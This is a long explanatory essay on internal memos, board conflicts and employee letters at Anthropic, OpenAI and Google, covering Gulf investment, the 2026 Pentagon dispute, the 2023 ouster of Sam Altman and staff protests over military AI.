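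Amodei estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest. He wrote that Anthropic would gain a great deal from access to that capital and would find it substantially harder to stay on the frontier without it. He admitted that the investments would enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it", but he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He proposed to limit the harm by taking only "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", so that the investors would not gain leverage over the company.

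Staff could have disputed this argument on several grounds. The size of the Gulf's funds shows that the money was available, but not that Anthropic needed it, since other investors might have supplied enough. An employee could also accept that the company needed the money but deny that staying on the frontier was a good enough reason to take it. This is the most fundamental objection, because Anthropic's founders had justified the company partly by the influence that a leading lab has over the others.

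The third weak point is the word "purely", because an investor with no board seat and no say in the business can still have influence if the company hopes it will invest again. WIRED quoted Amodei acknowledging this. He wrote that the prospect of later investment could give the investors some soft power, and that Anthropic should hold firm if they asked for more. His answer depends on Anthropic's leaders being willing to lose a large investment when they most want it.

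The plan was also hard to reconcile with what he had said in public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the message with his earlier argument that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Amodei could reply that a passive shareholder sets no terms. Whether that is true again depends on whether such a shareholder gains the soft power he was worried about.

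The press accounts quote Amodei but none of the staff who answered him. Anthropic went ahead with Gulf investment. Its $13 billion funding round that September included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026. So the message seems to have explained a decision that leaders had largely made. Still, employees who later saw the terms of a deal could check them against the promise of "purely financial" investment.

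### The Pentagon memo that leaked in March 2026

Amodei wrote the second leaked memo on Friday 27 February 2026, which he later called a difficult day for the company. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Within a few hours, President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. That designation would restrict military contractors' use of its models. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

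Amodei responded that day in a 1,600-word message to more than 2,000 employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* gives a full account. OpenAI's contract let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, with technical safeguards to block misuse. Amodei called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military work.

Amodei concluded for technical reasons that limits had to be in the contract, where a lawyer could enforce them. A model asked to pick a target cannot determine whether a person will approve the strike. If it is asked to analyse a million phone records, it cannot determine whether they belong to Americans, or whether the government bought them from a data broker. It may refuse when a user describes the task honestly, but the user can lie about where the data came from.

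Amodei thought existing government policy was not enough. The Pentagon required human involvement in decisions to fire weapons, but Hegseth could change that rule on his own. Near the end of the negotiations, Amodei wrote, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this very suspicious, because the phrase described exactly the use that worried Anthropic most.

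Employees could assess this part of the memo on its merits. An engineer who had built safeguards could dispute the 80%, and a lawyer could explain how hard it is to enforce a contract against the military. The rest was much more personal. Amodei accused Sam Altman of lying and of trying to undercut public support for Anthropic. He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise". He also called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch", which he attributed to "selection effects", meaning that OpenAI tended to attract and keep a certain kind of person.

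The insult undermined what Amodei had described as his main concern, which was to stop Altman's account from convincing OpenAI's staff. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the memo leaked on Wednesday 4 March, it drew criticism even from people who had sympathised with Anthropic. They pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits. These accounts include no reply from Anthropic's own staff, so it is unclear whether anyone had told Amodei the same thing in the five days before the leak.

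Amodei apologised for the tone of the post the next day in *A statement from Dario Amodei*. He said the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was already out of date. He told The Economist that it was an unpolished Slack message in the informal style he uses with employees, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026). He did not say which of the post's claims he still believed, so an employee who had repeated the 80% figure to friends at OpenAI over the weekend could not tell whether he stood by it.

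One part of the memo was in fact out of date, because OpenAI had revised its contract on Monday 2 March after criticism from the public and its own employees. The revision banned deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data. This addressed the kind of surveillance that had worried Amodei, though lawyers thought the word "deliberate" left a gap. The memo was still secret on Monday, so the leak cannot have caused the change.

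The damage to Anthropic is harder to measure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the memo put the company's negotiations with the Pentagon in jeopardy. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and that the leak infuriated officials and encouraged them to carry out the threat. But Hegseth had announced the designation before Amodei wrote the memo, and the Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic on the same day as the leak. At most, the memo ended a chance of settlement, and nobody outside the talks can judge how large that chance was. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation, although a court in California had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

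Albergotti thought the memo was pointless as well as risky, since Amodei's employees already knew from his public stand how he felt. But it also told them things they had not known, such as the disputed phrase in the contract, and they needed such details to judge whether Amodei had been right to walk away. He could have given them the details without the insults.

### Memos that give orders

On 1 December 2025, in his best-known memo of recent years, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Google's new Gemini 3 model had just overtaken OpenAI's on several tests. Three years earlier, Google had started its own code red in response to ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, Altman told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and said OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising and AI agents for health and shopping. He also set up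 a daily call for those responsible for improving ChatGPT and encouraged staff to move between teams temporarily.

The code red decided a question of strategy. An employee could reasonably have argued that advertising mattered more, because OpenAI had to pay for its computing, or that the company should ignore a rival's test scores and work on something new. But her manager might have moved her team before she had written two pages. Disputing a code red is also harder than disputing Amodei's view of Gulf money, because she would be arguing against the work she is doing rather than an opinion she can reject while carrying on with the same job.

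It is much harder to tell what an order achieved than whether staff carried it out. OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 model ten days after Altman's memo, but a frontier model takes months to develop, so the order can at most have sped up the last steps. The company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, which suggests that the advertising delay was short.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sent a similar memo in April 2026. He is not Google's chief executive, but engineers had good reason to treat the memo as an order because of his share of Alphabet's votes. According to Penchan, a website that summarised The Information's reporting, Brin told Google DeepMind's engineers to "urgently close the gap on agentic execution". He meant that Gemini was worse than Anthropic's Claude at agentic coding, in which an AI system writes and revises software over many steps with little help.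 DeepMind had already reached the same conclusion in its own assessment.

Brin required every Gemini engineer to use Google's internal agents for complex tasks. The reasoning is that engineers who depend on a tool will find its faults and have a strong motive to fix them. He also had DeepMind form a special team under Sebastian Borgeaud, who had led the first stage of training for Gemini models, and took part in it himself. In another memo a year earlier, Brin had called 60 hours a week the sweet spot for productivity.

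Compulsory use of a tool makes it harder for leaders to learn what engineers think of it. Google ranked teams by how much they used Jetski, its coding tool, and a spokesperson described "enthusiastic adoption". If 90 of 100 engineers freely chose to use a tool every day, that would be strong evidence that they find it useful. But if a founder has ordered them to use it and their team's rank depends on it, all 90 might prefer a competitor's. Leaders would then need another measure, such as how often engineers discard the tool's output.

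Google's engineers also posted memes mocking AI coding on Memegen in the month after Brin's memo. Nobody has shown that the memes were a response to it, but they were about the tools he had told people to use. Penchan also cites a single report that Google let some DeepMind engineers use Claude for their own work shortly before its developer conference in May. If that is right, the company had quietly loosened the rule within weeks.

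### Do written reasons widen the argument or narrow it?

Many of Anthropic's staff would say that Amodei's essays make disagreement easier, and there is a good case for that, because readers can test the premises of a written argument. For example, when Amodei wrote that "OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot" to Trump, he conflated OpenAI with its president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a pro-Trump fund, while OpenAI later said that it had never donated to a super PAC. A colleague who knew the campaign finance records could have corrected Amodei in one line, which is much harder when a chief executive makes a passing remark on stage.

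Staff can also quote a leader's writing back to him, but that doesn't stop him from changing course. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a public pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. It blamed competition and the lack of regulation. Critics quoted the old pledge, but Anthropic went ahead. In the Pentagon apology, Amodei described a post to the whole company as not his considered view, so his staff can't be sure which posts they can hold him to.

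The number of people Amodei has persuaded may constrain him more. During the Pentagon dispute, Reuters reported a warning that he could no longer be seen to give in without alienating a core group of employees and customers. Because he had explained his position so fully, staff had a standard by which to judge any settlement.

Other people who deal with Amodei think the essays mostly spread his own views. 凤凰网 reports that he seldom listens to anyone outside his inner circle, and that one investor compared him to a religious leader. The Washington Post used similar language in the title of its November 2026 article, *Inside an AI prophet's secretive visions for humanity's future*. On this view, staff may argue freely about the subjects Amodei raises, in the terms he has chosen, and gradually stop thinking about others. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes a related argument by critics of "radical transparency",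 the hedge fund manager Ray Dalio's policy of blunt feedback at every level. They argue that such a culture can make employees more guarded.

Much of the evidence for the inner circle comes from investors, who complained that Amodei ignored experienced people in the industry. When a director suggested a campaign to improve AI's image by advertising its use in drug discovery, Amodei immediately refused. But a chief executive can ignore investors and still listen to researchers, who may be harder to replace. Staff evidently aren't always in awe of him, since some joked that he had "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's online nickname.

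Agreement among the staff doesn't show which reading is right. Gregory Allen, a defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credits Amodei with winning over AI researchers who had distrusted the national security establishment. He contrasts this with the 2018 revolt at Google over its Pentagon contract. Amodei's reasons may have convinced the researchers, but those who objected to military work may also have avoided Anthropic, left it or kept quiet. Amodei attributed the supposed gullibility of OpenAI's staff to selection effects, which could also explain the agreement at his own company.

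A better test would be to look for cases where Amodei changed a plan because of a reply to one of his posts. No such case is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that replies don't change his plans, because a reply that improved a decision would rarely leak. The public record does show that staff learn far more about their leader's reasoning than Google's staff usually do from an all-hands meeting, but not that they can change his mind on a large question once he has published his answer.

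Anthropic's growth may make it harder for Amodei to share frank essays with all his staff. Former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it hired. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public. US law generally forbids employees to trade on important information that other investors lack, so the more Amodei tells 5,000 people about the business, the more often Anthropic may have to stop them from selling their shares. He could avoid that by sharing his frankest essays only with a smaller group, but then most staff would no longer see the arguments they are supposed to check.

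## Confidential memos to the board at OpenAI

A senior employee who thinks the chief executive should go can write privately to the directors, who have the power to dismiss him or her. She has to persuade only a majority of the board, which may have six members, and doesn't need her colleagues' votes. But if her colleagues don't know about the memo, they can't correct its mistakes before the directors act, and she can't find out in time whether they would accept the result.

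OpenAI is the best-documented case because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, made private emails, texts and sworn testimony public. In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and the chief scientist, helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive with a secret memo, but Altman returned within five days. Three years earlier, private arguments over how to run OpenAI had led Anthropic's founders to leave.

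### From the "Countries" plan to Anthropic

In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were deciding who should run it and whether to make it a for-profit company. Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed Altman directly to say they "haven't been able to fully trust" his judgements, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. They also asked whether his main motivation was really AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). According to notes from the time, Altman disliked how much the two told the rest of the team, which he thought was distracting people.

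OpenAI also needed money, because Musk was withdrawing. Five people told the journalist Kevin Roose that Brockman and Sutskever devised the "Countries" plan, an auction in which the United States and other governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take such an important technology away from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money for research. Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for his book *The AGI Chronicles*, described the plan in a September 2026 article in The Atlantic, which 龙 recounts in detail in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. In another Chinese account of the article, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), the plan began as an international project to share AGI's benefits and risks, and only later became a contest for early access among countries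 that included China and Russia.

In December 2017 Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to object to the idea of auctioning AGI to countries. He argued that the plan would speed up an arms race, could lead to human rights abuses and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. The last point was the hardest to answer, because a non-profit that had promised to benefit humanity would be selling its main invention to the highest bidders. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei's email and OpenAI's denial could both be roughly true if executives discussed an auction without formally proposing one. The company shelved the idea once Microsoft invested, so nobody can tell whether Amodei's email would have stopped it.

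Amodei's later disputes with Altman were partly about whether Altman was telling him the truth. When OpenAI was testing GPT-3 with selected customers, Amodei asked for the list of approved customers and later found a longer one. He also wanted the Microsoft contract to protect the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with any project that was closer to safe AGI and to help it instead. According to 龙, Altman told him that Microsoft had refused, and Amodei concluded that Altman had given way or never asked. 量子位 reports that Altman doesn't remember the dispute. At least one objection from Amodei's allies succeeded, when Jack Clark, the head of policy, stopped Altman from giving the rapper Kanye West early access to GPT-3.

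Colleagues disagreed about who was at fault. Amodei believed that OpenAI's leaders would abandon any safety measure that got in the way of business. Some managers suspected him of using safety to gain power, and one former colleague recalled that he would try to win arguments by calling his own position the moral one. An article in To Vima also attributes the split partly to rivalry over power and credit. According to 凤凰网, Amodei made many of his team's Slack channels and much of its code private while OpenAI still encouraged researchers to share their work. This may have kept dangerous findings from spreading, but it also kept colleagues from following the group's reasoning.

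In 2020 Amodei gave Altman his conditions for staying, including a veto for the safety team over product launches. He expected Altman to refuse but hoped to push him towards a compromise. Meanwhile, Amodei and six colleagues used a secret Slack channel to discuss recruits, funding and computer chips for a new company. They named the channel BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business school term for what you will do if talks fail. After OpenAI refused the veto, the two sides negotiated terms that the group called "the divorce". The leavers could recruit OpenAI's staff for a few weeks, then not for a year, and could take some internal research documents. Both sides promised not to criticise each other in public.

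Much of the staff found out at a video all-hands in December 2020. Altman opened with research news, then handed over to Amodei, who announced that the seven were leaving to start an organisation focused on safety. Clark, one of them, had just typed in the chat that he loved everyone when OpenAI removed all seven from the meeting. The company also cut off their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops.

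Secrecy did the seven little harm, because they could leave without anyone's consent. They had to persuade only the people they hoped to recruit, and could do most of that after the announcement. Sutskever's task in 2023 was harder, because he needed OpenAI's staff to stay and work for a different chief executive.

### The 52-page memo

Sutskever testified in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. After several departures in 2023, the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. With Sutskever, they could outvote Altman and Brockman four to two, but if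 one of the three had sided with Altman, the vote would have been tied.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Fortune, 2026). He then talked to all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. The directors therefore already knew his conclusion when they asked for evidence. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and another about Brockman.

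On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining executives and setting them against one another. Most of his examples were about how Altman managed people rather than what OpenAI should build, but one concerned a release. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what the company's lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Murati later testified that Altman had said the model did not need the review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

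Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had checked very little of what she told him. He wrote, for example, that Altman had lost his earlier job running Y Combinator, which funds startups, because of similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about this, Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or Brockman about the claim that the payments company Stripe had once "essentially" fired him. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

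Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had. He testified that the experience had taught him how important first-hand knowledge was. Murati has since said that everything she shared was accurate, but the directors could not tell which of the second-hand claims were reliable without talking to more people.

Sutskever also had a personal stake. In an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". One example Sutskever gave was that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

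Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in an email set to disappear. He testified that he was worried about leaks, and that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions go away if he had learned of them.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman over a video call and made Murati interim chief executive. Following legal advice, the directors said publicly only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the decision moments before the dismissal.

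Staff questioned Sutskever at an all-hands that afternoon. The Information reported that when one asked whether this was a coup, he replied that he could see why they would use the word but that the board had done its duty to the non-profit's mission. He also agreed that the board's handling of it was not ideal. Business Insider reported that staff then heard two examples of what Altman had done wrong. He had supposedly given two people the same project and told two directors different things about the same employee. Both examples were weak, because either could happen by accident in any growing company. The only other explanation staff got was one vague sentence, although the directors had read 52 pages.

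Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The principle is defensible, since a non-profit set up to make AI safe should prefer no company to a dangerous one. But employees who heard about her reply had good reason to think the board would not protect their jobs or shares.

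That weekend the directors also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it, and that the other directors were much more open to the idea than Sutskever, who was very unhappy with it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. 龙 reports that during the crisis an Anthropic communications executive, concerned about a possible leak, asked Dario Amodei to delete a Slack message in which he had called Altman and OpenAI evil.

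Murati had supplied much of the evidence for the board's decision, but she did not defend the decision for long. In texts that became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, she told Altman that things looked "directionally very bad" for him and that she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the decision. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Altman and Brockman were working for Microsoft by Monday, though in the end neither took up the job.

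More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter to the board. They threatened to resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. Altman returned the next day under a deal in which Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

D'Angelo stayed on the new board, and Bret Taylor, a former technology chief at Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined him. The staff did not choose them. Altman had suggested all three to Nadella by text. Microsoft's executives also discussed candidates with Altman, and Scott gave one, Diane Greene, a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire.

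### Why the directors believed it and the staff did not

OpenAI's management told the independent directors very little. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported Toner's testimony that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised that nobody had told her. Documents from two executives who worked with Altman were therefore unusually valuable to the board. They also supported what Toner and McCauley already believed. Toner testified that the dismissal resulted from a pattern of behavior, including Altman's resistance to board oversight, rather than any single incident.

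The directors did not hear the other side of the story. Altman hadn't seen the memo, and Sutskever had not asked the other people in the incidents he described for their versions. The memo may have changed fewer minds than its effect suggests, because its readers were already close to a decision.

Staff had their own experience of Altman, and many had done well under him. They knew much less about the independent directors, who were asking them to accept a serious accusation without seeing the evidence. If Murati had described the GPT-4 Turbo episode at the Friday meeting, staff could have asked Kwon whether it was true. They might still have wanted Altman back, but they would have been arguing about what he had done instead of guessing at it.

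The new board later hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, but that his conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had acted without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. The summary supports the criticism of how the old board used the memo, but it is weaker evidence about whether the accusations were true, because OpenAI did not publish the full findings and Altman had helped choose the directors who received them.

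### Whether secrecy was justified

Sutskever had good reason to fear that Altman would act first. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he and Altman had discussed asking her to leave the board, and that he himself had supported the idea at least once. If Altman had helped an ally take her seat, Sutskever's four-to-two majority would have become a three-three tie, which would have blocked Altman's removal.

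Sutskever also feared retaliation. In one section of the memo, he accused Altman of subtly punishing Murati for critical feedback. Whether or not he was right, an executive who read that would hesitate to hand over screenshots. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) shows that critics inside OpenAI still have some reason to worry about their jobs.

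Every extra reader of the memo made it more likely that Altman would find out. If each reader independently had a 2% chance of telling him, the chance that he would hear of it would be about 6% with three readers and 33% with 20. On those numbers, Sutskever was right not to circulate the memo among senior staff to try to build support.

The directors could still have checked the evidence by asking a lawyer to question Kwon, Lightcap and three other witnesses in confidence. Nine people would have known, including the lawyer, and the risk of a leak would have been about 17%. The directors could then have dropped any claims that proved wrong and learned whether any executive would defend the rest in public. Sutskever thought the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

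Once the board had dismissed Altman, he could no longer act before it did, so the directors could have given staff a detailed account. They didn't, partly on their lawyers' advice and perhaps also because the screenshots would have identified Murati. Both reasons are understandable, but the board's silence after the dismissal probably did more damage than its secrecy beforehand. Altman's supporters could talk to employees all weekend, while the directors said almost nothing in reply.

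### The share sale and Microsoft's offer

The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, unrelated to how the board handled the memo. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Many employees stood to receive millions of dollars. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and indicated it would proceed only if Altman returned. An employee could therefore have signed the letter to save the sale, even if they believed every accusation against Altman.

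Microsoft made the threat to resign much more credible by offering jobs to everyone who left. But some of those who signed were probably bluffing. Business Insider later reported that employees really did not want to work for Microsoft, and many would presumably have looked elsewhere or stayed.

The number of signatures also overstates how many people would have objected on their own. The first 50 people to sign took a risk, because the board could have replaced them if it survived. Once 600 had signed, signing was safer than refusing, since anyone who refused might have been left in a company with hardly any staff or had to explain the refusal to Altman when he returned. Colleagues called and messaged some of those who hesitated, pleading with them to sign.

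People could sign the letter without believing that Altman was honest. Sutskever said in his deposition that the accusations in his memo had been his view when he wrote it, and that he had later come to believe OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

Money and Microsoft's offer best explain why the staff's threat was so strong, but the board's secrecy and silence better explain why hardly anyone inside OpenAI defended the board. More openness might have won the directors some defenders, but it would not have revived the share sale or made Microsoft withdraw its offer. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than anyone else at the company and both signed the letter, so showing the evidence to all 770 employees might not have reduced the number of signatures by much.

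## Letters signed by employees

OpenAI's staff collected more than 700 signatures within days in November 2023 because the whole company was already arguing about the same crisis. Most organisers of employee letters have to find their supporters first. The signatures they collect show the level of support more clearly than a Slack thread or a meme, since everyone who signs has endorsed the same wording.

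### From a draft to a count

A few employees usually write a draft letter and show it privately to colleagues they trust. Some ask for changes, and the organisers may have to choose between making a stronger demand and getting more signatures. They then approach people whose signatures will reassure others, such as a director or a well-known researcher, before sending the letter round internal mailing lists and chat channels. Finally, they deliver it to the chief executive, publish it, or both.

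The early signatures matter most because many people will sign only if enough others already have. Suppose 300 people at a lab agree with a letter against a military contract. Forty will sign whatever happens, 60 will sign once they see 40 names, and 200 will sign only after 100 others have. The first 40 bring in the 60, those 100 bring in the 200, and all 300 sign. But if one of the 60 is on holiday, the count stops at 99 and the 200 never sign. Opinion at the lab is the same in both cases, but executives see 99 objectors instead of 300. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of threshold model in 1978.

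Organisers of an employee letter can collect conditional signatures so that people don't all wait for others to sign first. Each person promises to sign if at least a certain number of others do, such as 100. The organisers keep the names secret until they have enough promises, and can then publish them all at once. This works only if people trust the organisers with the list.

Anonymous signing reduces the risk that makes people wait. If 100 of the 200 are waiting only because a manager might see their names, they can sign anonymously immediately. The count rises from 99 to 199, and the other 100 then sign too. But executives can't tell whether an anonymous signer is a vice-president or an intern, and outsiders may suspect that some signatures are fake.

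Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" in February 2026. Its organisers, who worked at neither company, verified that every signer worked at one of the two. When the letter had just over 450 signatures, about half the signers had given their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The signers wanted both companies to reject the Pentagon terms that Anthropic had refused. A public count of signatures could help counter what they saw as the government's attempt to make each company fear that the other would give in, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quoted them.

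### Google's letters about military work

Google's staff have been writing letters about military AI since 2018, when they learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. About 4,000 employees signed an internal petition asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Management defended the work at first. At least 12 people resigned, and Google let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google also published AI principles, pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. But it kept the right to do other military work, and Palantir took over Maven.

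In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter citing Google's AI principles. TIME reported that they wanted leaders to investigate whether armed forces were using DeepMind's technology through Google's cloud service, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent military use in future. An executive told a staff meeting that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands.

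Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a co-author cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a blog post explaining the change. Staff who objected to a military contract could no longer say that it broke the company's own rules.

A year later, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking Google to adopt Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*, Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. An open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" eventually drew about 800 signatures from Google employees and 100 from OpenAI employees.

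By April Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter urging the company to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not enforce any limits on these networks, which are separate from the internet, because it would not see what its models were doing. The organisers also cited a Pentagon policy that stops outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that Google had proposed wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human control, but the Pentagon wanted to allow "all lawful uses".

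Google signed the agreement with the Pentagon within days. The agreement described Google's models as "not intended for" the uses that staff feared, but *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that this wording placed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, replied to the objectors in a memo that working with governments on national security would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. One DeepMind researcher complained that the closest management had come to an answer was a memo on military partnerships that did not explicitly mention the deal. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, said that leaders had mostly encouraged staff to trust them to sign good contracts.

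### Why Maven was easier to stop

Google had far more to lose by refusing the Pentagon in 2026 than in 2018. Maven was worth a few million dollars to the company. By 2026 the military AI market was worth tens of billions, and the Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing its terms. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms.

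The Maven contract also had an end date, so Google could give in by not renewing it. In April 2026, staff needed the company to abandon a deal it was about to sign.

There were fewer signers, too. The Maven petitioners made up nearly 5% of a company of about 85,000. The April letter had around 1,000 signatures by early May, roughly half a percent of a workforce that had since more than doubled. Some of that fall may be because organising had become harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had responded to the protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter, so they couldn't be swayed by how many others had signed. A third of the first 580 signers also withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

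Current and former employees said layoffs and automation had weakened their bargaining power. That explanation fits ordinary engineers better than leading AI researchers, whom rivals were hiring away from Google. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* reported that Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, had gone to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, though it did not connect either move with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, did resign over the military contracts, and anonymous sources said the deal often came up in exit interviews. Google denied that people were leaving in large numbers because of it. It said it was losing AI staff at a lower rate than a year earlier and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted them.

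The consequences of refusing probably mattered most. OpenAI faced a louder protest over its own Pentagon contract, including a customer boycott and a senior resignation. Sam Altman apologised and renegotiated parts of the contract, but OpenAI kept it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said that OpenAI's version seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. In 2026, staff and customers could apparently still improve the terms of a lab's military deal but not prevent it.

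Some of DeepMind's London staff then sought union recognition, which was harder for management to ignore. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there backed the bid (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). They wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Google had ten working days to recognise the unions or agree to mediated talks before the unions began a legal process to compel recognition.

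On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A spokesperson said the unions had asked to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". If they win recognition on those subjects alone, Google will not have to negotiate with them about its work with the Pentagon. One researcher hoped that a union could still win staff a place in ethics reviews or on Alphabet's board. The researcher said that staff had never had very direct leverage and had succeeded by making controversial projects too difficult to continue.

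### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July by employees of the leading AI companies, warned that labs might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people could understand or control it. It said each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not oppose the signers' employers.

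The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Outside experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules and a way to verify that competitors were obeying them. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, made the danger much easier to imagine.

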